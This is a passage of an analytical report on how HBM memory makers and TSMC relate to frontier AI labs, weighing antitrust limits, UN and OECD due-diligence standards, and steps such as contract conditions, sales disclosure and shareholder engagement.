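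Building fewer factories would hurt nearly everyone who buys memory, because ordinary DRAM would stay expensive for longer. The buyers with the least money would be the first to go without. A memory maker that wanted to restrain frontier AI without raising phone prices would have to keep building factories while limiting the share of its wafers used for HBM.

Either kind of restraint would also deprive people of some of the benefits of AI. Patel argues that most of the value the models create goes to their users and not to OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI lists biology, robotics, and image and sound generation among the other uses of AI computing power. Since smaller users would lose access first, a modest cut could sacrifice many of these benefits while barely slowing the work that critics object to. A larger and longer cut would reach the labs and slow that work more relative to the benefits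 lost, but the total loss would be greater. Whether it is reasonable to accept that loss depends on how likely one thinks frontier models are to cause a catastrophe.

### Why the makers cannot agree to hold back

If the three HBM makers all cut output by a tenth, none could take the others' customers, and replacement supply would have to come from China's CXMT, which is only beginning to make modern HBM. But competition law forbids the three to agree on such a cut. Under the US Sherman Act, a deal among competitors to limit output is as illegal as a deal to fix prices, because limiting output raises prices.

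These companies have broken that law before. From 1999 to 2002, the leading DRAM makers secretly coordinated the prices they charged computer manufacturers such as Dell and Apple. Four of them pleaded guilty to charges brought by the US Department of Justice.

| Company | Year the case was announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | 2004 | $160 million |
| Hynix, now SK hynix | 2005 | $185 million |
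| Samsung | 2005 | $300 million |
| Elpida, which Micron later bought | 2006 | $84 million |

The fines came to $729 million, and several managers went to prison. Micron also took part but avoided prosecution by cooperating with the investigation.

Good intentions would probably not protect a new agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Memory makers who agreed to limit HBM for the sake of AI safety would be making much the same argument.

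A court would also have reason to doubt the makers' motives, because they could profit from an agreed cut. If cutting HBM output by 5% raised the price by 15%, revenue would rise by about 9%. The makers already face the *Garciaguirre* lawsuit over the scarcity of ordinary DRAM, and any record of them discussing output together would help the plaintiffs.

Each company may still decide independently to produce less. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an earlier suit accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of restricting DRAM supply together, because similar decisions by competitors were not enough to suggest a conspiracy. One maker could even limit its output hoping the others would follow, provided they had not arranged it, but each of the others could then take its customers.

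A government could impose the limit that the companies cannot legally agree on among themselves, and US law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. Most of the political pressure now is for more memory. By July 2026, nine industry associations had asked the US government to help expand supply and ensure that consumer electronics firms got a share, according to CSIS. The three makers have warned that intervention could distort the market. The electronics firms might still support a limit on HBM alone, because the freed wafers could be used to make memory for their phones and laptops.

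## What do the suppliers know, and what do standards of business conduct ask of them?

A supplier that isn't ready to refuse orders can still ask its customers questions, attach conditions to a sale, or tell a government what it has sold. International standards of business conduct already call for such measures, and how much they call for depends on how closely a firm is connected to a harm. The memory makers have become much more closely connected to frontier AI since 2025, because they now deal directly with the labs and have invested in one of them.

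### Ties between the memory makers and the labs

Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent in October 2025 to supply memory for OpenAI's data centres, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). The companies announced the letters after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met both firms' chairmen and South Korea's president in Seoul. *OpenAI and Samsung Sign Agreement to Build Global AI Infrastructure* (Hamberger, 2025) describes Samsung's letter as covering technologies essential for training and running AI models.

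DIGITIMES reported that the letters cover HBM and ordinary DRAM, and that Samsung and SK hynix both confirmed a figure of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. DIGITIMES presents this figure as the amount OpenAI wants to buy, but OpenAI's account, relayed by Sun (2025), gives it as a production target for the two memory makers. A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw. The letters are therefore better evidence of what the two firms knew about their customer than of how much they will sell to it.

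The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested in Anthropic, in its May 2026 funding round. Anthropic called them "strategic infrastructure partners" and said the money would help it "stay at the research frontier". The round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round*. Large cloud companies provided $15 billion. The other $50 billion, which bought about 5% of Anthropic, came from the three memory makers and more than 20 other investors, so none of the three can have bought much of the company in that round.

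Micron has a separate agreement to supply Anthropic with memory and storage for the systems on which Anthropic develops and runs its models, according to Techzine's *Micron invests in Anthropic and supplies memory for AI infrastructure*. Herald Business' *Circular-trading concerns raised as Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix also join Series H* adds that the two companies will jointly study how HBM performs in AI data centres. StorageReview's *Micron and Anthropic Form Strategic AI Infrastructure Partnership* reports that Micron already uses Anthropic's model, Claude, in its engineering and manufacturing.

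Micron has invested in Anthropic, sells it memory and uses its product. Investors worry that circular deals like this make demand look stronger than it is. The investment also gives Micron a second reason, beyond memory sales, to want Anthropic to succeed.

SK hynix's sister company SK Telecom has owned part of Anthropic for longer. It paid $100 million for about 2% in August 2023, and Anthropic has since issued new shares that reduced the stake to about 0.3%, according to Digital Today's *SKT adds investment in Anthropic, joins Series H funding*. SK Telecom invested more in June 2026. Herald Business' *SK Telecom reappraised as AI play from defensive telecom stock* values its stake at around 4 trillion won (about $3 billion).

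SK Telecom may also have had unusual access to Anthropic's technology. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic let SK Telecom use Claude Mythos, and that a dispute over this access preceded US export controls on Anthropic's most powerful technology. If so, people at SK Group, though not necessarily at SK hynix, have used one of the models that critics worry about.

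In July 2026, the group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said that Anthropic had asked SK hynix for supplies to make its own chips. Chey was on stage in San Francisco with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the time (King (2026), in *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*). A lab that designs its own accelerators can negotiate directly with a memory maker, without going through Nvidia or a cloud company. It is less clear whether any labs were among the customers that reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines.

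TSMC doesn't appear to own part of any leading lab. However, it makes Google's TPUs, and Google DeepMind trains its models on them.

### What each firm knows

A supplier may know that its parts go into AI chips, that some of those chips train frontier models, or that a particular training run is dangerous. The evidence for each kind of knowledge differs greatly.

| Firm | Its parts go into AI chips | Some of those chips train frontier models | A particular run is dangerous |
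|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Yes; it makes HBM for Nvidia's accelerators | Yes; it has a letter of intent with OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic | No evidence |
| Samsung | Yes; it makes HBM for Nvidia's accelerators | Yes; its agreement with OpenAI covers training | No evidence |
| Micron | Yes; it makes HBM for Nvidia's accelerators | Yes; it supplies the systems on which Anthropic develops models | No evidence |
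| TSMC | Yes; it makes logic dies to each customer's design | Almost certainly; it makes the TPUs that Google DeepMind uses | No evidence |

A memory maker usually can't tell where a particular stack will go, but it can be confident about how its sales as a whole will be used. By the rough estimates given earlier, research and training at five leading labs use about 19% of the world's AI computing power, including about 2% for final training runs. If a maker sells 4 million stacks and they are spread evenly across that computing power, on average about 760,000 will be in use for research and training at those labs at any one time, including 80,000 in final runs.

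Nobody at a memory factory could know that a particular training run is dangerous. A memory stack leaves the factory months before its accelerator enters service, so the lab may not have planned the run when the memory maker sells the stack. Even the lab often can't tell what a model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it.

But responsibility doesn't require such specific knowledge. Lepora and Goodin also count what a contributor should have known. For a supplier, the relevant fact would be that frontier development as a whole may impose a serious risk. The suppliers' own customers have warned of such a risk. In 2023, Altman and Amodei signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

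A memory maker's executives may think that warning is mistaken, as some AI researchers do. None of the four firms' leaders seems to have made any prominent public statements about severe AI risk, so it is hard to know what they believe. But a company that sells to OpenAI or invests in Anthropic can't plausibly claim it had no reason to look into the risk.

The investments are also relevant to blame because Lepora and Goodin hold that shared purpose adds to it. A company that helps pay for a lab to stay at the frontier is closer to sharing the lab's aims than one that only fills orders.

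### Causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, are the most widely used standard for a company's responsibility for harm done by others. They apply to companies of every size and industry, and cover harms that might happen as well as ones that already have. The principles are not law, and the UN treats the responsibility they describe as separate from legal liability.

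What the UN expects depends on how the company is involved.

| The company's involvement | What the UN expects |
|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to put right any that has occurred |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its own contribution, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible, and help to put right any that has occurred |
| It has not contributed, but a business relationship links its products directly to the harm | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm; if it has too little, try to gain more; if that fails, consider ending the relationship |

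Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A company can gain leverage, for example, by offering incentives or working with others. In deciding what to do, a linked company should also consider how severe the harm is, how crucial the relationship is to its business, and whether ending the relationship would harm people's rights.

A relationship can count as crucial if it provides something essential that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. This fits Nvidia's dependence on SK hynix much better than SK hynix's dependence on any one lab. A memory maker that has sold all its output has other buyers waiting, so it could probably drop a lab without losing much revenue. Dropping Nvidia would be harder because Nvidia buys so much HBM. Even when a relationship is crucial, the UN expects a company to see change sooner if the harm is more severe.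 A company that stays in the relationship should be able to show that it keeps trying to reduce the harm.

What a memory maker should do therefore depends on whether it contributes to the risk or is only linked to it. If it contributes, it should stop, but if it is only linked, it may keep selling while it presses for change. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines contribution more fully in its 2026 guidance on AI. A company contributes if its activities combine with those of others to cause the harm, or if they cause, facilitate or encourage someone else to cause it, though minor contributions don't count.

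The OECD illustrates this with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. One buyer, whose record should have worried the seller, uses it to find and dismiss people who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm, because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm and the seller had not built in enough safeguards. A university buys the software for a study of productivity, then also uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. The seller has not contributed to that harm, because it had no good reason to expect the misuse.

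Most HBM sales resemble the sale to the university in that accelerators have many harmless uses and a memory maker selling to Nvidia doesn't choose who gets each chip. But the university's misuse was a surprise, whereas it is well known that some of Nvidia's chips train frontier models. "Directly linked" is probably the best description of these sales, though a critic could reasonably argue for "contributing".

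Micron's agreement with Anthropic is a clearer case. If frontier development is wrong, Micron is supplying memory for the wrongful activity itself, to a company that it knows is doing the development. Anyone who accepts the premise should probably count that as a contribution. The OECD also warns that a linked company can become a contributor over time if it keeps trading and does nothing to reduce the risk.

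Legal complicity is much narrower. The UN describes the usual standard in international criminal law as knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime. Training a frontier model is not a crime, so the standard doesn't apply. But the UN also notes that the public may see a company as complicit if it benefits from another company's abuse, and the memory makers' investments expose them to that charge.

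### The OECD's guidance on AI

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in late February 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *OECD Publishes Responsible AI Due Diligence Guidance for Multinational Enterprise*. All OECD members, 17 other governments and the EU back the guidance, as *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* explains. The members include South Korea and the United States, where the three HBM makers are based, but not Taiwan.

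The OECD addresses companies that supply inputs for AI, companies that develop or operate AI systems, and companies that use them. It lists semiconductor manufacturers among the suppliers. Its recommendations for a supplier include:

- finding out which of its business partners develop AI systems, and what kinds of system;
- asking the high-risk ones which safety standards they have committed to, what risks they have found, and what they are doing about them;
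- consulting outside assessments, such as AI safety ratings, if a partner won't give enough detail;
- using its leverage, for example through contract terms, by making future business depend on good conduct, or by raising concerns with regulators;
- ending the relationship as a last resort.

SK hynix could begin by reading the safety policies and test results that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish, which would take little effort. Leaving them unread would not protect the company from blame for what it should have known, though a cautious lawyer might still advise against reading them, because a company that looks into a danger will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

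One exclusion makes it less certain that the guidance covers HBM makers. The OECD says the guidance does not cover "supply chains of hardware inputs", such as mining and the manufacture of hardware components. HBM is a hardware component, so a memory maker could argue that the guidance doesn't apply to it. But the OECD refers readers to separate guidance on minerals and electronics manufacturing, which suggests that it meant to exclude harms that occur while companies make hardware, such as injuries in a mine. This is the more natural reading, since otherwise it would make little sense to list semiconductor manufacturers. A memory maker would then follow the other guidance for its factories and the AI guidance for its dealings with labs.

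The OECD also names semiconductor manufacturers as possible "control points", companies that are few in number and deal with many others. It suggests that other companies concentrate their checks on control points, because these may already be checking their own business partners. If the HBM makers are not, companies that rely on them to do so would be falsely reassured. The OECD also notes that a customer may find it impossible to stop dealing with a chipmaker. That dependence gives the chipmaker more leverage.

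The guidance clearly extends to what customers do with a supplier's products, but it is less obvious whether it covers catastrophic risk. Its examples of high-risk uses include some that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but not AI systems escaping human control. The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and expects each company to work out which risks matter most in its own case.

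The OECD tells companies to rank those risks by how likely and how severe the harm is. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Extinction would score as high as possible on all three. If the chance of a billion deaths were one in a thousand, the expected toll would be a million deaths, far more than a chipmaker is likely to find in any other risk linked to its business partners. A company that took such a chance seriously would have to put it near the top of its list, while one that thought the chance was close to zero could leave it out. The OECD provides no estimate that would settle the disagreement.

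### Objections to the guidance

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that lobbied for stronger wording, complains that the OECD does not list the many harms AI can do or explain how governments might misuse it. The missing list matters for suppliers because they have little experience of assessing AI. A memory maker using only the OECD's examples might check for discrimination in hiring software but never consider the risk of losing control of AI.

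The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group in Southeast Asia, objects to the whole approach. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco argues that talk of "risk" turns violations of people's rights into probabilities that companies can manage or accept. This complaint is fair for harms that are already happening, such as abuse of workers, but weaker for a catastrophe that may never happen, because any sensible discussion of one has to consider how likely it is.

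Linis-Dinco also objects that the guidance leaves out hardware supply chains, uses no stronger word than "consider" for what companies must do, and is voluntary. The last two objections apply fully to the memory makers. SK hynix could consider ending its dealings with a lab, decide not to, and still have followed the OECD guidance.

The OECD does have a complaints procedure, however. Each participating government runs a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints about companies based or operating in its country. Anyone can bring a case about such a company's operations anywhere in the world. The office offers mediation and publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations.

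A campaign group could therefore ask the South Korean office to examine whether SK hynix has looked into the risks posed by the labs it supplies. It could probably bring a similar case against TSMC in the United States, where TSMC has a factory. Neither office could fine the company or order it to stop selling. But a case could make the company publicly explain what it had done about a risk that its customers describe, which no protest has yet achieved.

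### The suppliers' own rules on end use

These four firms' restrictions on the use of their products mostly concern export controls and legal liability. All four have had to screen Chinese customers under US rules, so they have staff and procedures for refusing a sale. Those procedures cover who the buyer is and where it is based, but not how an American lab tests its models.

All four also belong to the Responsible Business Alliance, an electronics industry group. Its code of conduct covers labour, health and safety, the environment and business ethics in how companies make products, and members are expected to pass it on to their suppliers. It does not cover what customers later do with the products. Samsung also has principles for ethical AI, but they are meant for the AI it develops and uses itself.

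Samsung and Micron restrict use in the legal notices on their memory data sheets. Micron does not authorise its products for applications in which a faulty part could cause death, injury or severe damage. Samsung usually states that its products are not intended for life support, medical or safety equipment, or military use. These notices mainly protect the makers from lawsuits if a chip fails, whereas the memory in an AI disaster might have worked perfectly. Samsung's mention of military use is more relevant, because it shows that a memory maker can name a purpose it does not intend to supply.

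SK hynix and TSMC have both found their products in places they say they did not send them. In 2023, SK hynix opened an investigation after its memory turned up in a Huawei phone. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die matching one it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei accelerator. TSMC supplied that die even though it had the complete design. A memory maker sells much the same stack to many customers, so it can hardly expect to be better at spotting diverted products.

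BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* explains that technology companies often sell through other firms and so lack a full view of who buys their products or how people use them. The UN's human rights office still expects them to act. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) says that, under the Guiding Principles, companies should influence their business partners as well as examine their own practices.

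None of the four suppliers appears to have published a policy that makes sales depend on how a lab develops, tests or releases its models.

### Steps short of refusing orders

A supplier could write conditions into its contracts, preferably ones that outsiders can see being met. A lab could agree, for example, to publish a safety policy, let independent experts test its most capable models before release, and report serious incidents. A promise not to use the memory for a dangerous training run would be nearly worthless, because the supplier couldn't check it.

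The OECD suggests that a company can keep some leverage after a sale by restricting services that the AI system needs, such as updates or customer support. That doesn't help a memory maker, since HBM needs neither once it is in an accelerator. A memory maker's leverage comes from memory it has not yet delivered. SK hynix has already settled the terms for years of deliveries under its long-term agreements, so new conditions would be easier to attach to capacity it has not yet committed. While HBM is scarce, many customers would probably accept mild conditions to secure supply.

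The main weakness of such conditions is that they would cover few sales. Labs still get most of their computing power from accelerators that Nvidia, Google or Amazon designed, often through a cloud company. To cover those accelerators, a memory maker would have to persuade each company in the supply chain to pass the conditions on. Supplying labs directly would make this easier, so Anthropic's plans for its own chips could give SK hynix more influence as well as more responsibility.

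One memory maker acting alone might also lose customers to the other two once the shortage eases. Khan's *Applying the UNGPs to Technology* reports that, in BSR's experience, solutions are often more effective across a whole industry than at one company. Competition law rules out a joint cut in output, but the OECD says that genuine joint efforts on responsible conduct typically do not break it, and advises companies to consult the authorities when in doubt. A shared requirement for independent safety testing would be much more likely to be legal than an agreement to make less HBM, provided it wasn't a disguised limit on supply.

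Disclosing sales is cheaper and doesn't require the supplier to know how anyone uses its products. Researchers now have to estimate HBM output from revenue and export statistics. If the three makers told governments how many stacks they shipped and to whom, officials could work out the most accelerators each designer could build. For example, a designer that received 2 million stacks could make at most 250,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. A large gap between that number and its reported sales would suggest stockpiling, smuggling or an undisclosed project.

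Such figures would not show how any accelerator was being used, and many ordinary things, such as packaging losses, could explain a small gap. The makers would want to keep their customers' orders secret. Detailed public figures could also help the three makers coordinate their output, so it would be safer to give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only totals, after a delay. With those precautions, disclosure seems the most practical of these measures, although it would reduce risk only if a government used the information.

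Suppliers could also support outside oversight of the labs. They already lobby governments about subsidies and export rules, and could use the same meetings to back mandatory testing of frontier models. Their support would carry some weight, because regulating their own customers is against their apparent interest. For the same reason, a supplier that owns shares in a lab may be reluctant to back testing.

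Those shares do give the suppliers another way to raise concerns. The OECD advises investors in AI companies to raise concerns with management, ask for more information and, where necessary, file shareholder resolutions or vote against directors. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and shareholders in a listed company usually have formal ways to do these things. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix own too little of Anthropic to win a vote by themselves, but Anthropic would find it hard to ignore a question about safety from a shareholder that also supplies its memory.
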